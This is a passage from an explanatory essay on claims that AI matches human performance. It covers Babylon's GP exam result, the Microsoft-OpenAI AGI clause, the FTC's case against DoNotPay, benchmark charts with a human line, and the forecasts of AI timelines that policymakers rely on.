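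The 72% was a poor human baseline, because beating a pass mark does not show that a candidate would beat a typical doctor. Some reports missed this distinction. Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, described the 72% as the average mark of real doctors. *'High-performing' cyberdoc puts British GPs on defensive* (Jackson, 2018) reported a claim that the chatbot had scored higher than "real live doctors".

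The questions weren't from a real exam either, because the Royal College of General Practitioners, which sets it, doesn't publish past papers. Babylon used publicly available revision examples instead. The college said these didn't necessarily represent the range or standard of the actual exam, and its vice-chair, Martin Marshall, called the comparison "dubious". Because the questions were public, Babylon's developers could also have seen them while building the system, though nobody has shown that they did.

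Babylon's second test gave a better comparison. The company wrote 100 questions and put them to both its system and seven primary-care doctors. The system got 80% right and the doctors between 64% and 94%, according to MobiHealthNews. With 100 questions, the margin of error on the system's score is about eight points either way, so it scored somewhere within the doctors' range. Postelnicu reports in *Researchers question Babylon claims that its system beat doctors at RCGP exam* that researchers who reviewed the company's study concluded that it "does not offer convincing evidence" that the system could outperform doctors "in any realistic situation".

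Marshall also made the much broader claim that "no app or algorithm will ever be able to do what a GP does." His reasons, quoted by BloombergQuint, were the trust between patient and doctor and a doctor's gut feeling that something is wrong. The criticism of the exam questions has held up well, but this forecast had as little evidence behind it as Hinton's about radiologists.

National Health Service patients could already choose Babylon's phone service, GP at Hand, as their official family practice, which the Royal College had criticised. Matt Hancock, a GP at Hand patient, became health secretary within two weeks of the exam announcement and said that autumn that he wanted the service to be available to everyone. In 2019 Babylon raised $550 million at a valuation of more than $2 billion, and in 2021 it listed in New York through a merger that valued it at about $4.2 billion. In August 2023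 its American business closed, the British company went into administration, and eMed bought the British operations.

The exam claim probably helped Babylon get attention and meetings, but it is hard to credit it with the large investment that came a year later. By then the company could also show investors a contract with the health service and a growing number of patients. Nobody has established how much the exam influenced the investors. Hancock had other reasons for his support too, since same-day video appointments appeal to patients whoever makes the diagnosis.

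The exam claim had even less to do with the collapse. By 2022 most of Babylon's revenue came from American health insurers, which paid it a fixed amount per patient to cover the cost of care. Babylon lost money when care cost more than that. It could have matched the average family doctor at diagnosis and still gone bankrupt, because accurate diagnosis doesn't lower the price of a hospital stay.

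### Who collects the savings

Watson and Babylon failed before anyone could test the last part of the argument, that a system which replaces people will earn what they earned. Suppose that it does the work well enough. The most a customer would pay for each attempt is

highest price = w × H − R

where H is what a professional charges for the task, R is the cost of checking the system's work, and w is the share of attempts that are good enough to use. Say a professional charges $400 for a report, checking the AI's version costs $100, and three versions in four are good enough. In the fourth case the customer has to pay the professional after all. The customer then spends an average of $200 on checking and replacement, and would pay at most $200 for the AI's attempt, half of what the professional earned. The company could charge the full $400 only if its system never failed and never needed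 checking.

Even the $200 figure holds only if customers can't go elsewhere. If two companies sell equally good systems that cost $5 per report to run, each can win the other's customers by charging less, and the price will fall towards $5. Most of the savings then go to the buyers. Peterson points out more generally that the developer of a productive technology may not capture the returns, because firms that control factories or distribution can take a share.

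AI companies are looking for ways to keep more of the money their models generate. OpenAI now lets some large customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a customer-support request, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. Customers then pay for the AI much as they paid the worker, and OpenAI bears the cost of failures. Companies could also take royalties on drugs that their models help to discover, or own businesses that use the models. For now, replacing people at one task also means hiring others to install the AI. Anthropic has committed $100 million to train 10,000 engineers who will help customers do this.

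### How share prices responded

Share prices reflect how investors expect an announcement to affect profits, not what they think of the system. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared two Chinese models that both appeared to be near the best in the world. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, had reportedly cost very little to train and run. Investors concluded that the industry might need less computing equipment, and shares in chip makers and data-centre firms fell sharply. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was also very capable but cost about as much to use as its leading rivals, and the market reaction fell more heavily on rival Chinese AI laboratories. Taboga argues that models anyone can download shift profits within the industry instead of eliminating them.

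To isolate the effect of news, researchers use an event study. They measure how a share has usually moved with a benchmark, such as a group of similar firms, and subtract the expected movement from the actual one:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × benchmark return)

Here β measures how strongly the share normally moves with the benchmark, and α is its usual drift. If a share with a β of 1.2 and no drift falls 5% on a day when the benchmark falls 1%, its abnormal return is −3.8%.

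*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) applied this method to Anthropic's announcements about updating old business software, especially programs in COBOL, a 1959 language that many banks still use. The study compared two groups of companies with seven other software companies over three trading days. The first group was eight firms that earn money by maintaining or replacing such software, including IBM, Accenture and Cognizant. These firms employ many of the professionals whose work the AI was supposed to do. The second group was 16 banks, insurers and payment companies that depend on old software.

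| News from early 2026 | Eight software-service firms | 16 financial firms |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January: Anthropic signals a move into services | −2.2% | −1.0% |
| 24 February: reaction to its software-updating tools | −6.4% | −2.6% |
| 5 March: Anthropic's report on jobs exposed to AI | 0.0% | −3.1% |

The February fall in the service firms' shares is too large to be ordinary noise, and it fits the idea that investors expected AI to take some of the firms' work. The fall in bank shares is harder to explain, because banks pay for this work and cheaper software updates should have helped them. The study calls its findings exploratory. It focused on 24 February partly because the groups differed most on that date, and choosing a date this way tends to exaggerate an effect. The benchmark is also doubtful, because it included Salesforce and Adobe, whose shares had fallen earlier that month on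 fears about AI.

Other firms gain from AI news. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (June 2026) looked at 29 model releases by leading developers and found that the American shares most exposed to AI beat the least exposed around those dates. A release brings news about price and speed as well as ability, so neither study can isolate the effect of a statement that a system matches people.

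The most dramatic episode of 2026 followed a product release, not a parity claim. On 30 January Anthropic released 11 plug-ins for its office assistant, Claude Cowork, including one that reviewed contracts, sorted confidentiality agreements and tracked compliance with regulations. On 3 February Thomson Reuters fell 16%, RELX, which owns the legal database LexisNexis, fell 14%, and Wolters Kluwer fell 13%, according to Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed*. Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse* adds that LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, lost nearly 20%. Investors inferred for themselves that AI would replace legal services, although Anthropic had warned that "AI-generated analysis should be reviewed by licensed attorneys", as DIGIT reports.

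Artificial Lawyer's *Claude Crash Impact on Thomson Reuters + LexisNexis is Irrational* (2026) argued that the sell-off made no sense for companies that own legal data. But investors could have sold without thinking that Claude was as good as a lawyer. Thomson Reuters' legal division brings in about half the company's revenue, and Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* places the threat in the company's software for automating legal work, not its archives. If the division also earns half the profits, a one-in-three chance of it losing them all would justify a fall of about 17%. The shares kept falling, and Fortune (2026) carried an article from the company's side that put the initial drop at more than 30%. A drop that large is harder to justify, because by the same arithmetic it implies a more than 60% chance that the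 division would lose all its profits.

### The AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft wrote a parity claim into a contract. The claim depended on OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion, OpenAI announced that it would license only its "pre-AGI technologies". This let it raise money for computing power without selling the technology it considered most important.

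The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Its definition of AGI uses almost the same words as the charter, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*. The definition omits nearly everything needed to test a parity claim. "Most" could mean most tasks, most jobs or most wages, "humans" could mean average workers or the best ones, and there is no method for measuring "outperform". According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived, and that decision would end Microsoft's licences. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from its own board's decision.

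A later agreement reportedly added a financial condition. OpenAI would have reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion, according to documents described in *The Information* and quoted by Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. This condition is much easier to apply than the charter's definition, but it isn't necessarily connected to human ability. A company could earn $100 billion from a system that most professionals outperform, or build one that outperforms everybody and lose money to competitors. The condition resembles an investor's target more than a test of intelligence, and Microsoft's plans from early 2023 aimed for a return of $92 billion, as Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports.

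The two companies rewrote the agreement in October 2025 and again in April 2026. The later columns of this table are based on the announcements by Microsoft (2025) and Microsoft (2026).

| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, with confirmation by an independent expert panel | No role in the announced terms |
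| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Ends at AGI | Lasts until 2032, but exclusive only until AGI | Lasts until 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | End at AGI | End in 2030, or earlier if the panel confirms AGI | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | End at AGI | End when the panel confirms AGI | Last until 2030, up to a total cap |

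The panel meant that OpenAI would no longer judge its own claim, but Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that it was unclear how the panel would work or which definition it would use. The experts would have had to choose the tasks, the workers and the measure before they could vote. Because the revenue share depended on the answer, each company would have had a reason to contest every choice.

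No panel ever had to decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition and process were unchanged. Two months later they announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison and The Decoder both read as the end of the clause. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration that GPT-6 Astra was AGI would have gone to the panel, and the payments would have ended if the panel had agreed. OpenAI's claim in September 2026 that AGI had probably arrived changed nothing that either company owed the other, as far as the announced terms show.

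### The robot lawyer

Consumers have less room to negotiate than Microsoft, but a regulator can act on their behalf. DoNotPay, an American company founded in 2015 to help people fight traffic tickets, sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". It used the investors' argument in its advertising, saying that it would replace the $200 billion legal industry with AI. In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, accused it of misleading its customers.

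According to the FTC's complaint, DoNotPay had not tested whether its service matched a human lawyer at producing documents and giving advice, had not hired lawyers to check the quality and accuracy of its legal features, and had not trained its technology on a comprehensive and current collection of laws and court decisions. DoNotPay's website displayed a quotation, attributed to the Los Angeles Times, saying that the robot's abilities were "astonishingly similar" to a lawyer's. FTC commissioner Ferguson pointed out that it came from a high-school student's article on a blog for young people that the newspaper hosts.

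DoNotPay settled, so no court ruled on the accusations. The final order, from January 2025, requires the company to pay $193,000 and to warn people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of the legal features. According to the FTC, it also bars the company from claiming that its service can substitute for any professional service unless it has evidence.

The Federal Trade Commission only had to show that DoNotPay had no evidence that its robot was as good as a lawyer, not that the robot was worse. An equivalence test also puts the burden of proof on whoever claims parity.

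DoNotPay was an easy case because it had tested nothing. A company with a benchmark result would be harder to judge, since the regulator would have to decide whether the test supported what customers took the advertisement to mean. GPT-4's pass on a simulated bar exam would not settle whether a subscriber can do without a lawyer. Babylon had an exam score and a published study when it told the public that its system was on a par with doctors, so a rule that required only some evidence might have allowed that claim.

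## How parity results entered policymakers' timelines

Officials who plan budgets, research or training need to know what AI will be able to do in five or ten years, and parity results seem to offer an answer. Machines overtook the human score on classifying photographs, then on transcribing telephone calls, then on answering questions about a text. If this continues, it seems possible to estimate when machines will match people at everything.

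### A line marked "human"

Many readers have met this argument as a chart in which each benchmark's curve starts near the bottom in the year the test came out and climbs towards a horizontal line for human performance. The original version appeared in *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021).

Benchmarks have different scoring rules, so the chart converts every score to a common scale. In the original, the best system at the test's release sits at −1 and the human score at 0. The scale is easier to read with the release at 0 and the human score at 100:

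position = 100 × (score − starting score) / (human score − starting score)

Suppose the best system scored 40 when a test came out, people score 80, and a current system scores 84. Systems have gained 44 points since then and needed 40 to match people, so the current system stands at 110, above the human line of 100. If more careful people had taken the test and scored 90, systems would have needed 50 points, and the current one would stand at 88.

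The chart therefore leaves out disputes about who the humans were and shows human performance as a line that looks fixed. On ImageNet, the scores of five trained people spanned more than five points, but the chart shows only one human score. A curve can also look steep because the first systems started close to the human score. On SuperGLUE, people led the first systems by about 18 points, so each point a system gained on the test moved it more than five points up the chart's scale. With a starting gap of 60 points, the same gain would move it less than two.

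Kiela and colleagues drew the chart to persuade researchers to replace fixed benchmarks, not to show that machines were nearing human ability. Such benchmarks used to last for decades but now saturated within a few years. They wrote that the field was "actually far from" human-like use of language. They proposed having people write questions that fool current models instead. Some models scored above 90% on standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but none exceeded 50% on the later rounds of three-choice questions written this way.

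In Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023), Kiela and three colleagues noted that scientists and publications had used the chart to show quickly that progress was accelerating. They called the old version "hopelessly outdated" and added newer tests. Our World in Data then renamed the curves on its page *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*. SQuAD became "Reading comprehension", GLUE "Language understanding", Switchboard "Speech recognition", and HellaSwag, a test of guessing how a scene continues, "Predictive reasoning". The new names give readers less reason to ask what the tests measure, although whether SQuAD measured reading comprehension was the main point in dispute. The data on Our World in Data's page still end in 2023.

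The chart shows how long AI took to reach the human score on each test, and researchers had chosen those tests partly because a computer could score them. Even with perfect labels, it would not show when AI would match people generally. Nobody knows how many more tests would be needed to cover everything people do.

### The chart in official reports

The AI Index, Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, makes similar comparisons. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* reports that the best ImageNet system improved by only 0.1 percentage points in 2022, that some systems beat the human baseline on other tests, and that the editors left out some benchmarks because so little had changed. In 2024 Nature covered the index under a headline that AI now beats humans at basic tasks. A reply titled *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* objected that the claim rested on particular benchmarks.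 The 2025 index compared AI with people on eight tests, from image classification to "PhD-level" science questions, according to Voronoi's *Comparing AI vs. Human Performance in Technical Tasks*.

The chart reached governments through the international reports on AI safety, which independent experts have written for them since the 2023 Bletchley Park summit.

| Edition | What it showed | How it qualified the comparison |
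|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | The chart, with a human line | The tests are "highly limited compared to real-world tasks" |
| January 2025 | The chart, with a human line | "Overly general comparisons" with people are "less meaningful" |
| February 2026 | Plain scores on four benchmarks | An "evaluation gap" separates test results from real-world performance |

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) placed its caveats directly after the chart and reported a general consensus that AI fell short of human-level reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) added that some early results came from systems that were not general-purpose. Because no single system had produced all the results, the chart could not show that one system had acquired all these abilities.

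The people compared were a mixed group, though the caption in the 2025 edition described them as "often experts". The human score on MATH, a set of competition problems, came from experts who included an olympiad gold medallist, while the score on SQuAD came from workers paid by the task. The same edition reported substantial disagreement about whether larger models would reach a broadly human level. Those who expected this pointed out that scale had already overcome many weaknesses of early models, and sceptics replied that the systems still relied partly on memorised patterns and lacked an understanding of cause and effect.

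The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, took another approach. In a chapter on language technology as it stood in 2021, Yvette Graham of Trinity College Dublin sorted tasks by how far research had come and by the skill a person needs to do them. One category held tasks for which people had begun to discuss human parity. Graham thought the question was natural for translation and transcription, which people do as work, but made less sense for labelling sentences, where the human labels define the right answer. According to Graham, nobody had yet discussed parity in text classification, the field that GLUE was built to test, although scores on GLUE had already crossed the human line on the chart.

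The OECD later rated AI on multi-level scales, with no single threshold for human parity. It placed the leading language models at roughly level 3 for language, because they had wide knowledge but struggled with reasoning and nuance. Apple's assistant Siri was at level 2. Officials can use such ratings to see what a system can do now, without any implied date for the next level.

### What researchers expected

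Surveys give officials dates directly. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016, a few months before Microsoft announced parity in transcription. Respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would translate languages by 2024, write high-school essays by 2026 and do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years.

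When Microsoft claimed parity in translation in March 2018, it appeared to have reached it six years ahead of the survey's forecast. DeCamp explained the mismatch in *What Does It Mean for Artificial Intelligence to Achieve Parity*. The survey had asked about translating most kinds of text in most popular languages as well as an untrained person fluent in both languages. Microsoft had compared its system with professionals, but only on news translated from Chinese to English.

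In 2019, nearly three years after Microsoft's announcement, five respondents to a survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gave a median forecast of seven years for AI to transcribe speech. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, put the solution of a long-standing mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, 27 years away.

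| Task | Researchers' forecast | Announcement | What re-testing found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 2024 | March 2018 | Two groups rejected the claim in 2018; by 2025 the best systems matched agency translations in many languages |
| Transcription | 2026 | October 2016 | Matched a careful professional on telephone calls in August 2017; accents remain a weakness |
| School essays | 2026 | March 2023 (GPT-4's exam results) | Critics disputed the marking of its bar-exam essays |
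| Famous unsolved problem in mathematics | 2050 | November 2026 | Computer checks confirmed the proof in under 48 hours |

The researchers' translation forecast was much closer to the re-tests than to the announcement. Their mathematics forecast was far too late. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came about 24 years before the forecast date, although it does not strictly meet the survey's milestone, which required AI to work without further human input. The two transcription dates are hard to compare, because a system can match people at transcribing telephone calls years before it can handle every kind of speaker.

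Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys of AI researchers, companies announced human parity in speech, translation and reading, but the date by which researchers expected AI to outperform humans at every task moved only from 2061 to 2060. By the autumn of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it was 2047. The respondents evidently gave little weight to parity results, and changed their minds after using a system that could do many things moderately well.

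The forecast date also depends heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, respondents asked to name the year for a given probability gave even odds of such AI within 17 years, while the answers of those asked for the probability by a given year implied 34. The date was 2047 for automating all tasks but 2116 for automating all occupations, though the two events should nearly coincide. Only 15% of the people invited took part, and the survey's organisers note that expertise in AI does not make someone a good forecaster.

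### "Already next year"

Official statements about human-level AI grew more definite within two years. In *Remarks of President von der Leyen* (2023), the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, told the Bletchley Park summit that she did not know how soon machines would be able to reason: "Some say they will exist in 5 years, some say not." In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, early in 2025, she said some people expected models to approach human reasoning within a year.

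In May 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told a conference on the European Union's finances that at the time of the last budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050." She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." *President of European Commission expects human-level AI*, a forum post that quotes the passage, suggests reading it as a general shift towards earlier dates, not as a precise prediction. She concluded that the budget would have to respond fast, because nobody could tell where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period.

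In November more than 70 scientists asked her to withdraw the statement, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. Their letter, which *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reprints, says the Commission had disclosed its sources after a lengthy process. The sources were statements by the chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The scientists called these "marketing statements". *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) found similar speculation in the Commission's AI Continent plan, which expects the next generation of models "to unlock a leap" in capabilities.

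The scientists were right about the evidence. The older date was close to what surveys of researchers gave, and the Commission replaced it with the forecasts of three executives whose companies profit when governments believe them. That financial interest is a reason to discount the forecasts, but it doesn't prove them false. In 2026 an AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, while METR's researchers judged that none of the tests leading models had designed for them was good enough to use. "Human reasoning" has no agreed measure, so each side can cite one of these results to claim it was right.

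### How forecasters argue now

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, defines human level by what an employer would do. An "automated coder" exists when a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. These definitions cover a whole job and specify which people the AI is compared with, while the chart is vague on both points. The forecasters still have to extrapolate from a trend, because nobody can observe the event in advance.

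In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) stopped using extrapolations of METR's time horizons as their main anchor, because nobody knows which horizon, if any, corresponds to an automated coder. They now prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that the amount above 1 doubles at a steady rate. If uplift were 1.5 today and that amount doubled every six months, uplift would be 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 5 after 18 months.

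Estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers often come from the programmers themselves, who can be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study of older AI tools in which experienced developers believed the tools were making them faster when they were actually 19% slower.

In November the group brought its dates forward sharply, mainly because of METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks on the investigation and combined many test results into one index, according to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026). The index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used a figure of 1.7, which is the normal pace of 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9. It then applied several methods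 to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive.

| What they extended | Date |
|---|---|
| Recent progress in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July to September 2027 |
| Share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

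All the update's co-authors now expect this researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the dates rest on data from one company. METR's estimate is also uncertain. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of test questions, the index's speed-up ranges from 1.1-fold, which would leave almost nothing to explain, to 2.9-fold. METR removed from the public version its evidence that growth in computing power could not account for the change. In August, the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November at under 4%. The surprise may mean that the model was wrong, as Lifland and colleagues concluded, or that the new measurement was too high.

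In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted, a figure they later revised to 75%. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved the median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasters who publish their errors are easier to trust than executives who don't, but a date that moves by more than a year within a few months is a poor basis for a seven-year budget.

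These forecasts share two premises with the old chart. The first is that progress on tests with clear goals and checkable results, which make up most of METR's index, carries over to work that nobody can score. The index can support a forecast about all research only if this is true. The second is that human ability is a point on the same scale as the machine's. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* makes this explicit by placing people of different skill on a scale built from many benchmarks, and extends the trend to reach the top performers in October 2027. Several human levels are better than one line, but the article acknowledges that data on human scores are sparse and inconsistently collected.

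Others expect a longer wait. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an explosion in AI progress would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, which is not comparable to the AI Futures Project's 2027 date for automating research at an AI company. Erdil's 20% can be more closely compared with the project's 35–65%, which covers a period one year shorter.

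### Acting too early and too late

Officials who act on a premature claim can do lasting damage, as hospitals would have done if they had stopped training radiologists in 2016. By late 2026, the opposite mistake, preparing too slowly, is just as easy to document. The 2026 safety report, published in February, lists solving mathematical and scientific problems that require "novel insight" among the things most experts agreed AI could not do. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came nine months later. The report also projected that, at the current rate, AI would complete well-defined software tasks lasting several days by 2030. By November, models could already finish checkable tasks that take a person about a working week. The report's warnings about benchmarks were sound, but an official who concluded that there were four years to prepare would have been badly wrong.

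Sound criticism of individual parity claims can lead people to ignore the overall trend. The critics of 2018 were right about SQuAD, but systems quickly caught up with humans on the harder tests that replaced it.

Whether it is worse to act on a wrong forecast or ignore a correct one depends on the decision. Suppose a retraining scheme costs €1 billion and would prevent €10 billion of losses if AI soon took over most office work. The scheme is worth funding if the chance of that happening exceeds 10%, so an official given estimates of 20% and 50% by two forecasters can approve it without deciding who is right. Closing a medical school's radiology programme because AI is forecast to replace radiologists would save little if the forecast were correct and cause years of shortages if it were wrong, so that decision would require near certainty.

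Lifland and colleagues ask for much more. They want the whole industry to pause developing the most advanced AI, and then want governments to negotiate an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman researcher safe. For a decision that large, the difference between 20% and 65% could matter a great deal.
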